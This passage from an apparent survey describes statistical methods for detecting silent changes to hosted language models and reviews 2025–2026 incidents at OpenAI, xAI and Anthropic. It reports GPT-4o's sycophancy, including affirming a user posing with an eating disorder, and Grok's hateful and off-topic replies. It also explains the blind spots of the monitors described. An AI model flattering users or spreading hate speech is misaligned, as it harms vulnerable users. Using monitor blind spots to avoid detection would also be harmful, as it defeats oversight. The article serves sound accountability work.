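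The researchers did estimate refusals for one group of questions, about which candidate was the most honest, the weakest and so on. They used GPT-4o mini to score how far each answer pointed to Trump, Harris, Biden, someone else or "unsure", and took the combined share for "someone else" and "unsure" as the refusal rate. This rate was above 40% for every adjective. It includes answers that discussed the candidates without choosing between them, so it is not comparable with AI Watchman's rates. The researchers averaged it over the whole study, but they have published all the answers, so others can calculate how often each model refused on each day of the campaign.

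## Statistical tests that detect any change in a model behind an API

A monitor that counts refusals misses every change that leaves refusals alone. Several research groups have therefore looked for tests that react to any change in a model, whatever its nature. They treat the model as a source of random answers. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of its answers to some set of prompts last month, and $Q$ the distribution this month. Outsiders can't see either distribution, but they can draw samples from both by sending the prompts and saving the answers. They then have to choose between two hypotheses:

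$$H_0: P=Q \qquad\qquad H_1: P\neq Q$$

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Its false-positive rate is how often it reports a change when there was none, and its power is how often it detects a real change.

Researchers often use a permutation test to decide whether a model has changed. They measure the difference between the old and new answers, then pool all the answers, repeatedly deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the difference each time. If the model has not changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the real difference should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Suppose a model answered "yes" three times last month and "no" three times this month. There are 20 ways to deal six answers into two groups of three, and two of them put every "yes"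 in one group and every "no" in the other, so the p-value is 10%. With five "yes" answers last month and five "no" answers this month, it would be 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

The obvious alternative is to rerun a benchmark and watch the score. DailyBench did this for five models, four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. At $1 per model per day, monitoring the 189 endpoints in their own study this way would have cost about $190 a day.

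### Comparing whole answers

Companies that host other developers' open models have a reason to alter them, since a model stored at lower precision is cheaper to run. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether the Llama models that nine companies offered in summer 2024 behaved like the versions Meta had published.

Their test needs a score $k$ for the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. They line the answers up and count the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the two distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

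$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(\text{old},\text{old}')]+\mathbb{E}[k(\text{new},\text{new}')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\text{old},\text{new})]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs of answers. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the terms cancel. Take a model that begins its answer with "Since" 73% of the time and "Sorry" 27% of the time, and suppose an update makes this 88% and 12%. Two old answers begin with the same word with probability 0.606, two new ones with probability 0.789, and an old and a new one with probability 0.675. The distance is $0.606+0.789-2\times0.675$, or about 0.045.

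Counting partial matches matters because two long answers are almost never identical. A test that counted only exact matches would find hardly any in a small sample, whether or not the model had changed.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some versions stored the weights at lower precision, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text. They took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and had each model continue them for up to 50 tokens. With ten continuations per fragment, the median power, or probability of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting 16-bit precision, the mildest alteration.

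In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and then tested it on the Wikipedia fragments. After a single pass through the 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. A monitor can therefore detect a change without asking about the subject the model was trained on.

For the commercial audit, the researchers ran Meta's weights themselves at full and at 16-bit precision, and counted an endpoint as failing only if its answers differed from both versions. Of 31 endpoints, 11 failed. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would be expected to produce less than one failure. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and Amazon's failed several, while those of Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed them all. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers published their code and data so that others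 can check the results.

Some gaps were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The Perplexity version's answers also varied too little. The paper prints three of its continuations of a reference to a book, and all three give the publisher and year as "St. Martin's Press, 1988", while Meta's weights produced different details each time. Altered weights could cause this low variation, but so could a server that ignored the requested temperature.

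Each of these audits cost less than a dollar and had a true control, because Meta's weights are public. The same test can compare a closed model with its own earlier answers, but collecting 250 long answers every hour from hundreds of endpoints would be expensive.

### One letter and one token

Chauvin and colleagues use a much smaller measurement. They send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A monitor that saw only the answers would need about 7,600 of them to estimate a probability near 27% to within one percentage point. An endpoint that returns log probabilities gives that probability in one request, apart from small noise from server load and hardware.

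To average out that noise, the researchers collect several responses from each period. They calculate the average log probability of each token before ($\bar a_i$) and after ($\bar b_i$), and take the mean size of the differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

If three tokens average −0.3, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.4, −1.3 and −3.2 in the second, the differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and $S$ is 0.2. A permutation test checks whether noise alone could produce a difference that large. Endpoints return only the top five to twenty tokens, so a token sometimes drops off the list. When that happens, the researchers give it the lowest value on the list, since its true value cannot be higher.

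The one-letter prompt "x" can reveal a change in how a model discusses, say, medicine, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter all the weights, which slightly shifts the model's response to every prompt. Longer prompts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

To compare methods, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 slightly altered variants of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the probability that a test of an altered model gives a higher value than a test of an unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

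| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Tokens per test (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 28 / 20 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | 210,000 / 9,900 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | 29,000 / 20,000 |

Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own paper, probably because many of the TinyChange alterations are much smaller. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall score does not clearly show that log probabilities are more accurate than the algebra questions. But at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

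Log probabilities were also more sensitive to small changes, reliably revealing the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights. The algebra questions reliably detected deletions only at about 6%, and Model Equality Testing only at about half. All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. After one training step, LoRA had changed the weights of one test model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. A provider that adjusts its model with LoRA could go undetected for longer.

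### What the hourly record showed

In the field study of 189 endpoints, the researchers did not know when providers had changed anything, so they used a much stricter alarm rule than in the laboratory. Each hour they calculated $S$ by comparing 24 hourly responses with the next 24. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The first condition filters out small shifts, and the second prevents repeated alarms from endpoints that are always noisy.

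The 37 suspected changes were spread over 29 endpoints and were found by analysing more than 1.7 million responses. The table gives tracking time in endpoint-years, so two endpoints tracked for six months each add up to one endpoint-year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
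| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 0 | 9 | 1.9 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models, so rates are a better comparison. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years. The other companies had 36 in 33.1, about ten times the rate, and one of them, Nebius, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly. People who choose an open model because its weights can't change may therefore get less stability than customers of a closed one, unless they run it themselves.

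Detecting no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or roughly one every two years and four months, if changes occur independently. The alarm rule could also have missed some changes. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule would probably miss the single steps of fine-tuning that the method detects in the laboratory. It would also miss a slow drift, because it compares only neighbouring days.

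*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's systems were changing. The paper studied the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI attaches to responses as a clue to the configuration behind them. It collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and concluded that none of the names, including dated snapshots, referred to a stable enough configuration. This is compatible with the previous result if most of the configuration changes hardly affected the answers.

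### Prompts on the edge between two answers

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models through one API, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the visible answer. A border input is a prompt for which two or more first tokens are almost tied for most likely.

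Such prompts are useful because lowering the temperature magnifies small changes in token scores. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. If one token had been ahead by a full point, the update would be invisible at these low temperatures, because the model would choose that token practically every time, before and after the update.

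The researchers proved a general version of this. For a prompt with only two plausible tokens, it reduces to a simple formula. If an update shifts the gap between the scores by $\delta$, and $p$ is the first token's probability at temperature $T$, the squared ratio of signal to noise is

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, a tie keeps $p(1-p)$ at 1/4 while $T^2$ shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ falls towards zero much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio goes to zero. This is the phase transition in the theorem, in which a prompt near zero temperature is either an extremely sensitive detector or a useless one.

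Exact ties are common in practice because computers round the scores and server noise changes which of two almost equal scores is higher. Without these effects, scores could take any value and would almost never tie exactly. B3IT therefore relies on the same noise that makes other comparisons difficult. To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying up to 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after 2,000. The search must be repeated for each model, because a border input for one model is no more likely than average to be a border input for another.

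On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, while Model Equality Testing, even when adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost.

### Eight changes in 23 days

In the live test, the researchers sampled each border input 50 times as a baseline, then sent it three times a day and looked for a change in the mix of answers.

Three answers are a small sample. If two tokens are equally likely, the second and third answers each match the first half the time, so all three agree 25% of the time even when the model has not changed. A rule that treated three identical answers as a change would therefore raise a false alarm on average one day in four.

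B3IT reduces this risk by using up to five prompts per endpoint. For each prompt, it calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each token's share of the answers. If the baseline is split 50–50 between two tokens, three new answers that all match one of them give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The average over five such prompts reaches 0.5 by chance only if all five produce three identical answers, which has a probability of $0.25^5$, or 1 in 1,024. That is still too high for a long study. The researchers tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, a total of 1,219 tests, so they could expect about one such coincidence.

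They therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Independent coincidences would almost never last that long. The rule also keeps a single bad day on a provider's servers from counting as a change. But it can't detect changes in the first or last few days of the study, and it misses some others. For example, if an update only settles each tie in favour of the token that was already slightly more common, the average distance does not rise above 0.5.

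Eight endpoints passed this strict test. One change that B3IT detected from the answers alone clearly matches a public record. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with about twice as many parameters.

Together AI (2026) announced the redirect in its changelog as one of several "same-lineage upgrades with compatible behavior". Its policy, published in *Deprecations*, is to redirect customers to such upgrades after three days' notice, but not to what it considers a new model, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". B3IT's alarm does not show whether the behaviour was compatible, since almost any new set of weights would break the ties. Customers who read the changelog knew about the switch, but people using a product built on the endpoint could easily have missed it. Less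 than four weeks later, Together AI retired the replacement too.

Two other alarms involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the services Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected its own copy of that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two companies may have made a similar swap. This evidence is much weaker, because it uses one company's changelog to explain what two others did. The remaining five changes have no known explanation.

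The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The two rates are not directly comparable because the alarm rules and endpoints differed. B3IT's endpoints were mostly cheap, with an average price of $1.20 per million output tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the companies' most expensive models.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector, Stability Monitor, with the same limitation. In December 2025 it correctly reported a change in the behaviour of a model hosted by the company Parasail, although no one had altered the model itself. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier.

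Stability Monitor sends the same prompts to every endpoint, 800 short requests at a time, so it does not need to search for new border inputs after each change. It converts the answers into embeddings and compares their distributions with the baseline. It adds up the evidence over successive rounds rather than judging each comparison separately, since an hourly test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Small changes take longer to detect. In trials on the researchers' own server, the monitor detected a new model or lower precision in the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

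Some endpoints are so unstable that an alarm means very little. In November 2025, nearly every test round on DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2 triggered an alarm, while the version run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none.

A statistical distance is also a poor guide to what users will notice. Gao and colleagues compared it with accuracy on a set of programming problems and found that the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. The distance can be large because a model now makes different mistakes, and it could stay small even if the model starts refusing requests on an important subject.

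For people who care about refusals, the most serious gap is that some changes never affect the answers to the test prompts. If a provider adds a filter that blocks questions about one election, or a router that sends them to another model, the answer to "x" stays the same. Fine-tuning and new system prompts are easier to catch because they can affect every answer. A change that only shortens long answers may also go undetected, because both "x" and the border inputs reveal only the first token. These tests are therefore better as a cheap trigger for fuller checks, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest, than as a replacement for asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects, as AI Watchman does.

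A test can also lose the access it needs. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenRouter began to require requests for GPT-4.1 to allow at least 16 tokens of output, which ruled out one-token tests there, although OpenAI's own API still allowed them. B3IT did not work at all on two Amazon endpoints for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the endpoints hid that reasoning and, with it, the first token. A provider could also learn to recognise a monitor's prompts and keep its answers to them unchanged.

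### Checking resold access

Many people reach models through relays, companies that resell access to other companies' APIs. A relay can charge for an expensive model and pass the requests to a cheap one, so customers want to know whether it currently serves the same model as the official API. According to *KBF* (2026), comparing a relay with its own past is a poor way to find out, because relays often change their suppliers and settings. The comparison would also miss a relay that had used the cheap model from the start.

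*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three such services. On one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test would not have certified the service as honest, because the test covers only the questions asked.

A cheaper test appeared in October 2026. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, exploit the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. When a prompt asks for a random number, letter or colour from a list, each model has its own favourites. The researchers use five such prompts. They collect 1,000 answers to each from a trusted source, usually the official API, and 50 from the relay, so each audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048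 for the four models they priced. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often the two sources chose each option. The five p-values $p_j$ then go into one statistic:

$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

This formula lets one revealing prompt outweigh several uninformative ones. If four prompts give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined p-value is 0.0005, whereas a plain average would be about 0.4.

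The researchers tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. Most substitutions gave average p-values between 0.001 and 0.0001, even when both models came from the same company. For the four models studied in detail, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. That figure slightly overstates the test's reliability, because it averages 15 dishonest cases with one honest case. Even with 99.5% of decisions correct, the test could wrongly flag almost 8% of honest relays.

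Honest relays are more likely to fail an audit if they change any settings. Miao and colleagues kept the right model but changed the instructions or sampling settings in 26 ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash almost always failed after moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A failed audit therefore shows that a relay's answers differ from the reference, but not that the relay has swapped the model.

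The reference answers can go out of date. Miao and colleagues save money by reusing the same 5,000 trusted answers for each model in later audits. If the official provider silently changes its model after they collect those answers, a relay that passes on the new version unaltered will fail the test.

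## Changes to GPT-4o, Grok and Claude in 2025 that the providers later explained

Most of the alarms that change detectors have raised on commercial services have no known cause, so it is hard to tell whether the detectors were right, and even harder to tell what they missed. In 2025, however, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each changed a chatbot in ways that drew complaints, and later explained what had happened. Researchers can judge a monitor against the causes and dates in these accounts.

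These cases are a biased sample, because companies explain the changes people noticed. Typical detection times are probably longer than those in the table, and some faults may never be discovered.

| Change in 2025 | Layer | Share affected | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | Model weights | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT, after a two-day rollout | About 5 days | Users; OpenAI was convinced by the fourth day |
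| Grok, February | System prompt | Not published | Not published; over by 23 February | Users who saw the instruction |
| Grok, May | System prompt of the bot on X | Not published | A few hours | Users, the same day |
| Grok, July | Old instructions restored by a code update | Not published | 16 hours | xAI, by its own account, the next morning |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Router | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days until the first fix | Users, over several weeks |
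| Claude, stray characters | Server configuration | Not published | Up to 8 days | Anthropic, after users' reports led it to investigate |
| Claude, compiler fault | Software that picks tokens | Not published | About 10 days, or 18 on one model | Anthropic on one model, users' reports on another |

### GPT-4o and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

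OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also included several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

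OpenAI's tests of the combined model also looked good. Users liked it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. This was weak evidence that the model wasn't flattering them, because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had probably helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

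OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, but not the number who used the faulty version. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update was therefore a deliberate silent change with an accidental result, which makes it hard to classify as either a policy or a bug.

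OpenAI's explanation covers GPT-4o in ChatGPT and mentions no API model. Willison (2025) describes the ChatGPT version as a custom one. A monitor that queried a dated GPT-4o snapshot would probably have detected no change. An API monitor could have detected the update only by querying an alias that OpenAI updated to match ChatGPT.

On such an alias, a test that reacts to any change in the weights would very likely have raised an alarm, but the alarm would not have stood out, because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year and each should have set off the same test. AI Watchman's method would have done no better. Its prompts ask a model to copy encyclopedia pages, which leaves little room for flattery, and one of its rounds takes twice as long as the episode lasted.

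A more suitable monitor would use a ChatGPT account to send prompts in which someone proposes a bad plan or asks for praise of poor work, and would count how often the model approves. If the approval rate rose from 20% to 50%, sending about 40 prompts before the update and 40 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. This is practical, but someone has to think of the prompts beforehand. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and still had no such test in its launch process.

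### Three altered prompts for Grok

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", which they could see because xAI did not hide the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and who, he said, had made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin said the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, but did not say how long it had been there.

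Grok's answers were a less reliable sign of the instruction than the prompt itself. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour only once, and by the morning of Sunday 23 February Grok was mentioning Trump again. In a conversation described by Euronews (2025), Grok called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation, but also revealed an instruction to ignore sources accusing him of spreading it. A monitor that recorded only the final answer would have counted that conversation as normal.

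The May incident was much easier to notice. For a few hours on 14 May, the Grok bot on X brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the usual code review. The company did not say who had done it or publish the altered wording. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the replies, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Anyone studying the incident afterwards had to rely on screenshots and other copies.

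In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's engineers looked for the harmful lines by running ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what each did. They blamed three passages, including one telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but they continued for some hours until the company disabled the bot, 16 hours after the update.

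### What publishing the prompts achieved

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publication should make changes to the prompts very easy to detect, since a program can compare each day's prompt with the previous day's and report every altered word. This comparison has no sampling error, so it needs no statistics.

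In July, the published prompts proved to be an unreliable record of Grok's instructions. Willison at first blamed two published passages, one telling Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and one telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Two days later, xAI blamed different lines, which had never appeared in the published history. Willison concluded that xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand and urged it to update the public copy automatically with every release. A monitor that relied on the public copy would have missed the real change and found a plausible but wrong explanation.

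xAI's explanation may itself be incomplete. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a change of prompt does not push other models into racism, so Grok must have had weaker safeguards to begin with. If so, the new prompt triggered the behaviour but the model's training made it possible. xAI's ablations show which lines mattered for Grok, but not how another model would have responded to them.

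Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in some of the July posts, and this became a popular joke online. When people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the joke and gave that as its answer. xAI fixed this with new lines in the prompt, which it did publish. Because the answer depended on what people had written online, a monitor could have mistaken the spread of the joke for a change in the model. Asking the same question with web search turned off would have helped to tell the two apart.

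### Catching a change that lasts a few hours

Chauvin and colleagues mention the Grok incidents in their paper on log probabilities as a reason to monitor models. All the xAI models they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. But the May and July changes affected the Grok bot on X, and a test of xAI's API would have missed any instructions given only to that bot. To detect those, a monitor would have had to post questions on X and read the bot's replies.

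It would also have had to do so often, because a monitor that checks once a day has only a two-in-three chance of catching a 16-hour incident and about a one-in-six chance of catching a four-hour one. The border-input test would have missed the May and July incidents because of its four-day rule, and the February one too if it ended as quickly.

Detecting the three incidents would have required different questions. In February, a monitor would have needed a question about Musk, Trump and misinformation. Such a question is reasonable to include on a test list, because a company's owner is an obvious subject for special treatment. In May, control questions about harmless subjects such as sport or software would have worked best, because an answer about South African politics would plainly be wrong.

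The July change to Grok would have been harder to detect. xAI said the restored instructions made Grok reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech, so a polite question posted on its own might have received a normal answer. A monitor would have to post the same question under both friendly and hostile posts, which raises an ethical problem if the hostile posts are public.

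### Three faults that affected some Claude users

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains the infrastructure faults that degraded Claude in August and September.

The longest-lasting fault was in the router. From 5 August, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

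About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted could still be much lower, because each person sends many. If routing were random, someone who sent 45 messages at the initial rate would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the same wrong server. Some users therefore received repeated poor answers while others saw nothing unusual.

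The other two faults began on 25 or 26 August and affected servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. One was a wrong setting that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious errors appeared in code. This fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

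To choose the next token quickly, Anthropic's software used an approximate method of finding the most probable ones. With some batch sizes, the compiler fault made this method return completely wrong results. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the fault in December 2024 with a temporary fix for another bug. The fault appeared when engineers removed that fix in August, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It undid the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model matched the fault.

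### Why diagnosis took weeks

Users began to report poor answers from Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures. The overlapping faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms.

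Anthropic normally releases a change to a small "canary" group first, which can reveal a fault that affects most requests but easily misses a rare one. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change, because they regarded it as routine.

An outside monitor would also have struggled. The table shows how many independent requests it would have needed for a 95% chance of reaching a misconfigured server at least once.

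| Where the monitor sends its requests | Share misrouted | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, early August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | about 1,660 |
| Google's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 748,000 |

Amazon and Google resell Claude through Bedrock and Vertex AI. A monitor that used only Google's service would have had practically no chance of finding the routing fault, and neither service had the other two faults. A monitor also has to send its requests in separate conversations, because sticky routing tends to send follow-up messages to the same server, so they add almost no evidence.

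A monitor can reach a faulty server and still miss the fault, because the server's answers may look normal. Suppose the wrong servers scored 60% on a benchmark and the right ones 80%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 percentage points. To detect that drop with 80% probability, a monitor would need about 980,000 answers before the fault and as many after it. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the drop would have been 3.2 points and the monitor would have needed only about 2,450 answers in each set, but it would have had about an hour to collect the second set.

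Tests of the first token have a similar difficulty. Let $P$ be the normal distribution of answers, $R$ the distribution on the faulty servers, and $f$ the share of requests that go there. Users then receive answers from the mixture $Q=(1-f)P+fR$, and the total variation distance between normal and current answers is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=f\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,R)\le f$$

Even in the worst hour, the true distance could not have exceeded 0.16, far below the 0.5 threshold that Chauvin and colleagues set for their border-input test. Averaging log probabilities has the same weakness. Where the endpoint returns log probabilities, a monitor could better detect partial faults by looking for individual responses that lie far from the rest.

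The stray characters would have been the easiest of the three faults to catch. A program can count how many answers to English prompts contain Thai or Chinese script. The normal count should be close to zero, so two or three cases in a day would justify an investigation. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing fault can show up.

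### Claude Code in 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had a different kind of cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model, and the company said its API was unaffected. Sending test prompts to the API would therefore have shown no change.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. Anthropic told users about the change in the product, so it was not silent. Most people kept the new default, and many complained that the tool felt less intelligent, so an announcement evidently does not ensure that users will connect a change with its effects. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

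The next change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Its tests had missed the bug because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce.

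Almost all the monitors described so far would have missed this bug because they send short prompts in new conversations. To catch it, a monitor would have had to start a programming task, wait more than an hour, resume it and check whether the model could still recall its earlier reasoning. Unusually high usage might have been an easier clue. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

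On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A monitor could probably have detected it much sooner from the length of the answers than from their quality. Opus 4.6 would have been the better model to watch, because its answers should not have become shorter without some other change. Opus 4.7 came out also on 16 April, so its short answers might have looked like a trait of the new model.

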